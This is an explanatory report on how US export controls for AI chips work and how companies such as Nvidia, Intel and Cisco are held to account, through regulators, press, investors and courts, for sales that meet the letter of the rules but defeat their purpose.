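# How AI chip companies are held to account when sales meet the letter of export rules but defeat their purpose

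## What export rules ask of a chip seller

AI chips are processors designed to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export, mainly to keep them from China's military and from Chinese developers whose models might serve it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions and decides on licences. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial goods that also have military uses.

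The letter of an export rule is what its text forbids, and its purpose is to prevent the outcome the regulator says it wrote the rule to prevent. Chip companies and their customers have often made sales that met the letter of the rules, or appeared to, but still let computing power reach users BIS meant to exclude.

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 a server maker in California takes an order for servers from a cloud company in Singapore. The seller checks the buyer, its directors and the shipping firm against every US list of restricted parties and finds no match. The chips in the servers need no licence for Singapore, so the seller ships the order. The servers go into a Singapore data centre and never leave it. A few weeks later the cloud company rents them out over the network to an AI developer in Beijing, which trains its next model on them. The developer can now use chips that it could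 not have imported without a licence, and on the usual reading of the rules at the time, the seller broke none of them.

The same shipment would need a licence today. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence unless the company receiving them is American or has an American parent. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop people from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The agency also made claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements like the Singapore one. Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the lawfulness of the Singapore example is open to some argument.

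### Chips, destinations and users

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control exports based on what the item is, where it is going, and who will use it and for what. A sale can need a licence on any one of these three grounds, even if the other two don't require it.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a code and a technical description. AI chips come under entry 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under related entries. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency replaced the original description of these chips with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. They turn on two numbers. One is total processing performance (TPP):

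TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

TPP includes a factor of 2 because a multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, consists of two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Chipmakers usually advertise a speed that already counts both, so TPP is usually the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for differences in precision, so a chip that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score from either. If the scores differ, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

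The other number is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only silicon with the non-planar transistors of modern manufacturing counts towards the area used to calculate performance density. A chip falls into the upper tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. A data centre chip that performs 400 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 3,200, which is below 4,800. If the chip measures 500 square millimetres, its density is 6.4, which still puts it in the upper tier. If it measures 800 square millimetres, its density is 4, which puts it in the lower tier, 3A090.b. Without the density test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to connect.

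When export rules set a fixed limit, chip designers know how far they can safely go. Nvidia designed several chips for China, including the H20, to fall just under the limits at the time. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under President Biden, told The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process". She said that officials' information kept changing and the rules had to change with it.

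Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on where it is going. BIS sorts countries into groups, and advanced chips need a licence for most of the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. China is in D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. Since October 2023 the requirement has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for chips that a company headquartered in Singapore could buy without one until November 2026. The rules still apply after the first sale. They cover reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within one country).

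Export rules also cover goods that never enter the United States. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence that is usually refused. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei by arguing that goods not shipped from the United States were not US exports, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China. In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over goods made anywhere with American inputs or know-how. The rule matters a great deal for AI hardware because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

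The end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR are the broadest. They cover particular purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and particular parties, such as those on the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* notes that they can apply to goods that are on no control list, and to listed goods that need no licence for the country in question. A chip not powerful enough to fall under 3A090 can therefore still need a licence because of who will use it.

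A company that ships a 3A090 chip to China without a licence breaks the rules, and BIS can fine it, even if it did not realise what it was doing. But many of the end-use controls apply only if the seller had knowledge of the forbidden use.

### What counts as knowing

BIS defines knowledge of a circumstance as including "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. A seller can therefore have knowledge even if the buyer admits nothing, but a seller who was merely careless and never suspected anything probably does not have it.

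BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" in the definition of knowledge, and judging sellers by what a reasonable person would have understood. These changes would have left careless sellers much more exposed to liability. In exchange, a safe harbour would have protected exporters who followed set steps. The definition in force in August 2026 still uses the older wording.

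For a long time, BIS seldom used its full definition of knowledge. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, sees an escalation in July 2025, when the Justice Department and BIS announced a $140 million resolution with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. BIS based its part of the settlement on what the company had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly probable, as well as on what it actually knew.

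BIS's "know your customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, sets out what a seller should do when a sale looks suspicious. It lists red flags, which are signs that a sale may be headed for a forbidden user or use. Its examples include a buyer who turns down installation that the price already includes, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and goods that do not fit the buyer's trade, such as several sophisticated lasers ordered by a small bakery. Once a red flag comes up, the seller has to inquire and then reassess everything it has learned. If there is a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, normally as a licence application. If the seller ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known of the forbidden user or use.

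Without a red flag, there is "no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire, verify, or otherwise 'go behind'" what the customer tells them, and they may repeat the customer's statements in their own export filings. Under this text, the Californian server maker could therefore accept the Singapore company's description of its business and never ask for a list of its tenants.

BIS tells companies not to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning about a sale. Its example is a firm that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real end use. Such a policy gives no protection and usually makes matters worse in an enforcement case. An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so if a salesperson hears over dinner that the servers are for a military laboratory, the company may be liable even if its compliance department never finds out. A firm with no procedure for passing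 such information upwards may be self-blinding for that reason alone.

Sellers of AI chips have even less excuse for not asking who the user is. BIS treats uncertainty about an item's ultimate owner or user as a red flag in itself, particularly for goods such as advanced computing items, whose sellers would normally know the user. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that sellers have no duty to verify what a customer tells them, unless a plausible, complete response from the buyer removes the uncertainty whether or not the response is true.

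### Checking a data centre buyer

On 13 May 2025, BIS set out in more detail what it expects of chip sellers in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Diversion is the movement of exported goods to an unauthorised user, place or use. The guidance lists eleven red flags, seven actions for due diligence (the checks a seller makes on a buyer), and information worth collecting. A full check on the Singapore cloud company would run roughly as follows.

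1. The seller establishes who the buyer is. It takes the company's name, address, website and line of business, and asks a new customer for its business licence. The date of incorporation matters, because a company founded after October 2022 may exist only to get round the controls. An older company deserves a closer look if it bought no advanced chips before that date, or if its orders jumped afterwards. So does one with almost no presence online, or with an address close to that of a party on a restricted list.
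2. The seller traces ownership to the ultimate parent and finds out where that parent has its headquarters. A buyer who refuses to say has raised a red flag.
3. Before doing business, the seller tells the buyer that the chips are subject to the EAR and would need a licence to go on to a restricted destination. It then asks for a signed certificate that names the parties to the sale, states the end use, and rules out weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A buyer who means to resell should name the next customer.
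4. The seller finds out where the servers will physically stand. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run this type of server. If it cannot show enough power, cooling and floor space, the servers may be going somewhere else. BIS calls it best practice for the supplier to visit, or to have an independent certified auditor confirm what the data centre has stated.
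5. The seller considers the size of the site. BIS wants additional scrutiny of data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of such servers, since they could supply enough computing power to train models for Chinese companies. An eight-chip server of Nvidia's H100 generation draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would feed roughly a thousand of them before any allowance for cooling.
6. Because this buyer rents out computing power, the seller asks whom it rents to. The buyer should attest that it does not give companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to the chips for training AI models. A provider that does not or cannot affirm that its users are not Chinese-headquartered has raised a red flag.
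7. The seller reads the answers against one another. A telephone number from the wrong country, a business that does not match the order, or a reluctance to sign any of the statements sends the seller back to the red-flag procedure.

These steps mostly involve collecting statements. Corporate registries and power capacity offer some independent evidence, and a site visit can confirm that the servers are in their racks that day, but none of this would show who logs in to them the following month. The steps are also advisory, so a seller that skips the site visit breaks no rule by doing so, though it will find it harder to argue later that it had no reason for suspicion.

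The May 2025 guidance changed the seller's position in one respect. Under the older guidance, a seller could wait for suspicious facts to emerge. Several of the new red flags arise when a buyer has failed to affirm something, so a seller who never asks a data centre customer about its tenants arguably already has a red flag. The prudent reading is that sellers now have to ask these customers.

Asking would not necessarily have stopped the Singapore sale. When BIS explained how its end-use controls applied to AI training, it tied the licence requirement to knowledge that the resulting model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If the cloud company had answered honestly that its tenant was a Beijing developer building office software, the seller would have had a red flag to investigate. If the explanation held up, the seller would have had no knowledge of a forbidden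 use and could have shipped under the text as it stood. A dishonest buyer would simply have signed the attestation. Yet the BIS document that explained the controls also listed "accessing datacenters with advanced ICs" (chips) among the Chinese practices that had led BIS to extend them abroad. The purpose of the controls therefore already covered rented chips about eighteen months before BIS wrote a general licence requirement for large-scale renting to Chinese companies.

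### Three kinds of conduct

Sales that defeat the purpose of export rules can be separated into three kinds of conduct, and the seller's responsibility differs in each. People often call them all loophole-seeking or smuggling.

Some lawful sales involve chips designed around a limit. Nvidia's A800 and H800 are the standard examples. After the 2022 controls barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, it made modified versions for Chinese customers, which BIS banned the following year, as The Wire China recounts. These sales required no deception, because Nvidia knew where the chips were going and the regulator could know too. The dispute is over whether a company should sell chips right up to a limit when it knows why the limit exists.

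Another is a lawful sale to a permitted buyer, after which someone diverts the goods or puts them to a restricted purpose. That party may be a smuggler who trucks servers across a border, which is plainly illegal, or a cloud company that rents them out, which may not be. The seller's own responsibility depends on how much it knew when it shipped the goods and how thoroughly it had checked.

The last case is a sale that looked compliant on paper but broke the letter of the rules. The seller's file contains a clean screening result and a signed end-user certificate, but the sale needed a licence and did not have one. The buyer may have lied in a way the seller had good reason to notice, or the seller may have misread the rule.

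Outsiders can find it very hard to distinguish a breach that looked compliant from a lawful sale that somebody later diverted. The shipping records may be identical, and the difference may be one email showing that a sales manager knew who the real customer was. Investigators can take years to find that email, and meanwhile the company can truthfully say that nobody has proved a violation.

### What can follow

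Fines and prison sentences under export law require a breach. BIS can impose civil penalties through its own administrative process, and for many violations it does not have to show that the company knew it was breaking the rules. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation ($374,474 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke a company's licences and bar it from exporting. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases and has to prove that the violation was wilful. The maximum criminal penalty under the Act is a fine of $1 million for each violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

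For large chip orders, penalties based on the sale's value can far exceed the fixed fines. An illegal $50 million server sale exposes the seller to a civil penalty of up to $100 million, twice its value. The Act's criminal fine is capped at $1 million, although a general federal sentencing law also lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain from the crime.

BIS can also act when a company has broken no rule. It can write a new rule, which normally applies only to later shipments. It can act faster against a single company with an is-informed letter, which tells the company that a particular item, buyer or use now needs a licence. The Wire China reports that officials used a private notice of this kind in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips weeks before the public rule appeared.

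BIS can also add a foreign party to the Entity List, and it warned in the May 2025 guidance that it might do so "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Arnold & Porter objects in *Rescind and Replace* (2025) that this threatens to punish parties who lacked the knowledge that a violation requires. That is a reasonable concern about fairness to a foreign data centre. But the threat does little to an American seller, which would lose only a customer because the Entity List is for foreign parties.

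BIS can attach conditions to a sale that needs a licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions include capping shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requiring buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that anyone can audit such promises well once the chips are in China.

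The remaining responses come from outside the agency. Congressional committees can hold hearings and demand documents from both officials and companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes House Democrats seeking records on whether the government mishandled a diversion investigation involving Nvidia. Private parties cannot enforce the EAR themselves, but they can sue if they have a legal claim of their own. Those who sue are most often shareholders who argue that a company misled them about its export risk. Investors can also press management through votes and engagement, or sell their shares. Journalists can trace chips to users the seller says it never dealt with, and they can publish without proof that anyone broke a rule.

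## Chips in Chinese surveillance systems: press, investors and courts

In November 2020 the New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia processors powered a computing centre used for surveillance in Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Low (2020) and SemiWiki's *China's Surveillance State Sucks Up Data* reproduce the article. The Urumqi Cloud Computing Center opened in 2016 and ran on the two companies' chips from the start. Its computers could process more surveillance footage in a day than a person could watch in a year. They searched the footage for faces and patterns of behaviour, tracked cars and monitored phones. Chinese security forces ran two data centres next door.

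The centre's existence was public. It entered the ranking of the world's fastest computers at number 221 in 2018, and new chips helped lift it to number 135 in November 2019.

### What the companies sold, and to whom

The chip companies sold to Sugon, a Chinese maker of high-performance computers, according to Nextgov's *Intel, Nvidia Face Questions from Lawmakers on Sale of Supercomputing Chips* (2020). Sugon built the centre, so at least one company stood between the chipmakers and the police.

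No export rule specifically restricted sales to Sugon or the Xinjiang police when the centre opened. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress restricted exports of crime-control equipment to China, but general-purpose processors are not in that category. BIS put Sugon on the Entity List in June 2019 because of its military ties. In October 2019 it added the region's police bureaus and several Chinese surveillance companies because of the repression in Xinjiang. The upgrade of November 2019 came after both listings, which raises the question of when the new chips were shipped, but the Times reported no evidence that any sale had broken the law.

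Intel said it didn't know when it sold the chips to Sugon that anyone would misuse them. It also said it no longer sold Sugon advanced chips for supercomputers, according to CRN's *U.S. Lawmakers Query Intel, Nvidia On Chips Used By China Against Uighurs*. Intel pointed to its human rights principles, which commit it to restricting or ending business with a partner once it learns that its products are being used for abuses. Like the knowledge standard in the EAR, this commitment depends on what the company knows, so a company that doesn't check how its products are used will rarely have to act on it.

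Anyone who looked could have found evidence of such uses. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, found at least eight Chinese police projects whose procurement documents required Nvidia and Intel chips for software that picks out Uyghurs. IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* reports that Intel condemned the practice and said it had not known about it. Nvidia, which had promoted its processors for Chinese "smart city" projects, did not answer questions. Two months before the Times article, Millward and Peterson (2020) had also warned in a Brookings Institution paper that Western companies were still selling Chinese firms chips for which China had no viable substitute.

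In December 2020 the leaders of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights there, wrote to the chief executives of Intel and Nvidia. The commission's leaders raised concerns about chip sales "to the companies and security agencies responsible for" abuses in Xinjiang and asked the companies to account for their possible involvement (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Chairs Ask CEOs of Intel and NVIDIA About Possible Involvement*; Office of Rep. McGovern, *Letter to Intel CEO re XUAR Surveillance*, 2020). Such a letter carries no penalty, and a company can answer it as fully or as briefly as it likes.

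### Standards outside export law

Critics had no clear breach of export rules to point to, but they could turn to human rights standards. The main one is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not law, but they set a higher standard for sellers than the export rules did in 2016.

Under the Principles, a company's responsibility depends on its connection to the harm. A company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop and help to put it right. A company linked to an abuse only through its products and a business partner should still try to prevent or reduce the harm. If it lacks the leverage to change what the partner does and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do.

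In human rights due diligence, a company assesses the actual and potential harm to people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on it. An exporter's checks are narrower, since they look only for a forbidden buyer or use. A chip seller with an order from Sugon in 2016 could have screened the name, found no restriction and shipped. Under the Principles, it would also have asked where the computer was going, who would run it, and what the police there were doing.

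In September 2020 the US State Department applied these ideas to surveillance in voluntary guidance for American businesses. It advised sellers to consider how a government could misuse a product, review that government's human rights record, and examine any distributors and resellers involved. It also suggested contractual safeguards and continued attention after the sale. The guidance covers products with surveillance capabilities, and a processor has none until someone installs software on it, so a chip company could argue in good faith that the guidance was meant for camera makers. Still, the advice about resellers fits Sugon better than the rest of the guidance does.

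### The Associated Press investigation

Five years after the Times article, the Associated Press (AP) published a much larger investigation based on leaked emails, internal documents and procurement records. *Detailed findings from AP investigation* (2025) concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state". According to the AP, the companies sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance firms, despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press.

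That conclusion covers the whole American technology industry, but the evidence on chips is narrower. In the version of its report carried by Fortune (2025), AP cites Nvidia's 2022 posts on WeChat, a Chinese social network. Nvidia wrote there that two Chinese surveillance firms, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train AI patrol drones and systems that recognise people by their walk. Nvidia told AP that those relationships had ended. It also said that it makes no surveillance systems or software, does not work with police in China, and did not design the H20 for police surveillance.

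These answers are compatible with what AP found, because surveillance firms can train their systems on Nvidia's chips even if Nvidia has no police customers and makes no surveillance software. But it is hard for Nvidia to claim that it did not know about these two cases, because it had advertised in its posts what the firms were doing.

AP also found that the American companies Seagate, which makes hard drives, and Thermo Fisher, which supplies laboratories, were still promoting their products to Chinese police at conferences and trade shows in 2025. Lawmakers of both parties called on companies to stop such sales. Senator Josh Hawley wanted technology companies to testify and complained that they seldom cooperated. "I think eventually we're going to have to subpoena these people," he said in AP's *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role* (2025).

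### *Cisco v. Doe*

Victims of surveillance had begun going to court long before this. In 2011, practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued the network equipment maker Cisco in California. They said that Cisco had helped build the Golden Shield, a system for tracking Falun Gong members online, and that the Chinese authorities had used it to find, detain and torture them.

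The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". They accused Cisco of aiding and abetting torture by others. One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against individuals. A trial court dismissed the case in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived most of it in 2023.

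On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) without deciding whether the allegations were true. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that the 1789 statute only grants jurisdiction, meaning it lets courts hear certain cases but gives nobody a right to sue. In 2004 the Court had left open a small possibility that judges could create such rights for serious breaches of international law. The majority ruled this out because creating rights to sue is a job for Congress and because such lawsuits nearly always touch on foreign policy. Without a right to sue over the abuse itself, there could be no claim for helping with it.

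The claim against the executives failed because the 1991 Act covers a person who "subjects" another to torture and does not mention aiding. The justices split six to three on the older statute and eight to one on the 1991 Act, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it.

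The allegations against Cisco were far worse than anything reported about the chip companies in Xinjiang. According to the complaint, Cisco's engineers in California customised the system for the campaign against Falun Gong, and the company advertised that use in China. A company that sold standard processors to Sugon, and says it did not know what they were for, would have been hard to sue even under the Ninth Circuit's reading of the law.

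The decision probably still matters to chip companies because, although few cases under the old statute reached a final judgment, some ended in large settlements. Jenner & Block argue that the threat of a claim may have restrained companies, and that the ruling removes this deterrent. The ruling quickly affected other cases. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* notes that another appeals court overturned a $42 million verdict for men tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

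The 1991 Act still allows suits against a person who orders torture, although that is unlikely to describe anyone at a chip company. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) mentions other legal routes, including state law, foreign law, and federal statutes on terrorism and human trafficking. EarthRights, a group of human rights lawyers, points to recent verdicts against the fruit company Chiquita and the bank BNP Paribas as evidence that such claims can succeed. Both companies were accused over payments or financial services, but a chip supplier's part in an abuse is harder to show.

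The Cisco plaintiffs are now relying on their state-law claims of assault, battery and false imprisonment. In September 2026 both sides filed briefs with the Ninth Circuit on whether a federal court can hear those claims. The plaintiffs argue that the 1789 statute still gives federal courts jurisdiction over a foreigner's state-law claim if the wrong also violated international law. Cisco replies that they raised this argument too late and that the Constitution does not allow such jurisdiction. The Transnational Litigation Blog's contributor, who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, thinks their reading of the statute is plainly right. If the Ninth Circuit disagrees, the plaintiffs may have to start again in a California court.

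### The Ukrainian suits

In December 2025 dozens of Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas, under state law, over Russian attacks that had killed or injured civilians. The central accusation, according to *Ukrainians sue US chip firms for powering Russian drones, missiles* (Belanger, 2025), is that the companies negligently failed to track chips that got round export controls and ended up in weapons. The plaintiffs argued that the companies "knew or should have known" that diversion was likely, according to a filing quoted by The Texas Lawbook. Because the claim was for negligence, they did not need to show that anyone meant to help Russia.

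This standard is lower than knowledge under the EAR, and the plaintiffs tried to use the export rules to meet it. At a hearing in May 2026, their lawyer argued that federal law requires sellers to know their customers and look for red flags, and that the companies had not taken ordinary care. Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, reports that Intel's lawyer argued that export control is a federal matter, so Texas law has no place in it. The lawyer for Texas Instruments said the companies were "selling lawful products that somehow — we don't know how — made it into Russian weapons".

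In the latest reported step, Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. He rejected the argument that federal law displaced the claims, but found that the plaintiffs had not shown how the companies' conduct caused their injuries (Curriden, 2026, *Judge*). His finding on federal law is useful to future plaintiffs because it means that federal export controls do not automatically shield a chip company from a negligence suit. Causation will still be hard to prove. A victim would need to connect a particular company's misconduct to the weapon that caused the injury, but Russian weapons contain chips from many makers, and an explosion destroys much of the evidence.

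Finding American chips in Russian weapons does not solve this problem. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) describes a drone, shot down near Kyiv, with American chips dated March 2026. If the dates are right, those chips reached Russia long after the 2022 controls, but the dates do not show which distributor let them through. Public enforcement has not solved the problem either. The same outlet counts $5.6 million in Commerce Department fines against six firms over exports to Russia since January 2025, an average of less than $1 million each.

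Causation may be easier to prove in a newer suit. TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian families sued the network equipment maker in New York in August 2026. They say its long-range wireless links were a key part of Russia's drone campaign. A complete, branded device is easier to recognise than a component inside a missile, but the plaintiffs will still have to connect Ubiquiti's devices to particular attacks.

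### Shareholders

Investors have had less effect than the courts. A shareholder who objects to how customers use a company's chips can put a proposal to the annual meeting, usually asking for a report on the company's checks. The vote is normally advisory, so management can ignore even a majority. In 2023, Texas Instruments' shareholders voted down such a proposal, on tracing the misuse of its products by end users. The Ukrainian plaintiffs later cited shareholder pressure, alongside press reports and government warnings, as something the companies had ignored. Even a failed proposal helps to show that the board had heard about the problem.

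The war in Ukraine prompted the proposal at Texas Instruments, and Chinese surveillance has not led to a comparable test of investor opinion at Intel or Nvidia. After *Cisco v. Doe*, investors who care only about returns also have less reason to press companies about surveillance, because lawsuits by its victims are now a smaller financial risk.

### Whether pressure changed any sale

No chip company has clearly given up a sale because of bad publicity alone. Intel stopped selling advanced supercomputer chips to Sugon, but Sugon had been on the Entity List for more than a year when the Times article appeared, so the law explains the change at least as well as the publicity does. Nvidia's dealings with Watrix and GEOAI ended at some point after 2022, the year the chip controls began, and Nvidia gave AP no reason that would show whether the controls or bad publicity ended them.

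Pressure worked better on Thermo Fisher, which said in 2019 that it would stop selling its DNA sequencers in Xinjiang, after human rights groups had criticised the police's collection of genetic data. It sold a specialised product to identifiable customers, so it could stop those sales without leaving the Chinese market. But six years later, AP found it promoting other products to Chinese police.

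Chip companies say they are in a different position because their parts are general-purpose and pass through many hands. Intel told IPVM that it did not always control where its chips end up. The argument is strong for the cheap components in Russian drones, which are also used in household appliances and which distributors sell in enormous numbers. Tracking each one would cost more than the part is worth, and a smuggler needs only a handful.

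The argument that a chipmaker cannot control how its chips are used is much weaker for the processors in a supercomputer. Sugon bought them directly, in quantity, for machines that take months to plan and need technical support. Intel and Nvidia could have asked Sugon where each large system was going and made later orders depend on the answer. They had leverage because China had few good alternatives in 2016, though they could not have stopped Sugon from lying or the police from buying similar chips through somebody else.

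Demand in Xinjiang has also continued despite the publicity and the export ban. In 2025 Bloomberg found plans to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, according to The Decoder. The project documents did not explain how the operators would get the chips. The plans also do not show that the police would use them, and one developer intended to lease its servers to a company that rents out computing power.

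## Nvidia's chips designed to fall below the limits: A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers and set their specifications to fall under limits that BIS had published. It therefore could not say, as it and Intel could about the Xinjiang computing centre, that it had sold ordinary processors to another company and did not know what would happen to them. Most Chinese companies could buy each chip without a licence until BIS changed the requirements for it.

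### The 2022 rule and the first two chips

Under the rule BIS issued in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two tests. Its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to reach 4,800. The speed at which it could exchange data with chips other than memory also had to reach 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions.

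The rules included the transfer test because developers train large AI models by spreading the work over hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, the processors sit idle. Chips with fast links are therefore especially suited to the data centres that train and run large models, according to *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023), which cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

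The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed either one. Nvidia's A100 had a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A Chinese distributor's specification sheet listed the A800 at 400, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. In March 2023 Nvidia also cut the transfer rate of its newer H100 to below 600 and sold the result as the H800. Nvidia left the computing power of both chips above the limit.

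Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to go faster, Euronews (2022) reported. The second claim mattered legally because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* quotes Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, who called the chip "a repackaged A100 GPU designed to avoid" the restrictions.

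Nvidia redesigned the chip quickly. Officials privately restricted the A100 in August 2022, and Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of that year. Regulators who need months to agree on a rule are at a disadvantage when a company can lower one specification of an existing chip in weeks.

### The 2023 rule

BIS spent the following year studying how well the controls worked and concluded that some chips they didn't cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those they did. The slower links had therefore done little to hold back Chinese developers. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits. It dropped the transfer test, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and relied instead on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits.

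The new rule also created a lower tier for chips that a well-resourced developer could still use to train large models. A data centre chip fell into this tier in either of two ways:

- its TPP was at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and its density was at least 1.6 but below 5.92
- its TPP was at least 1,600, and its density was at least 3.2 but below 5.92

A seller could export these chips to China without a licence if it notified BIS of the planned sale and the government raised no objection within 25 days. Chips below both tiers did not require this notice.

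Officials had argued for months about where to put the limits. The Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies rejected the idea, a person familiar with the discussions told The Wire China. So even within the government, officials disagreed about which chips defeated the purpose of the controls.

BIS announced the rule on 17 October 2023 and set it to take effect on 17 November. That month gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile, a risk BIS cited in the same document to defend acting quickly in 2022 rather than allowing a six-month delay. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on its data centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*. The notice covered the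 A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The original date still applied to other companies.

Nvidia's shares fell 4.7% on the day of the announcement. The company told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was strong. This is some evidence that Nvidia did not need these particular sales, though it wanted to keep its Chinese customers for the longer term.

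### Fitting the H20 under the new limits

The specifications of Nvidia's next chips for China were public by 9 November, eight days before the 2023 rule was due to take general effect. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that they had believed the rule closed every conceivable loophole. They reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new products, the most powerful of which was the H20, and that the company was "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

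The arithmetic is simple enough to check. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion 8-bit ones. Both give the same score:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Nvidia built the H20 on the same piece of silicon as the H100, which measures 814 square millimetres according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA H100*. That gives:

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) has the same density for the H20, and 19.4 for the H100. The H20 passes under every limit in the 2023 rule:

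| Tier | What the rule covers | The H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP too low |
| Upper | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP too low, by 32 |
| Lower | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density too low, by about 0.3 |

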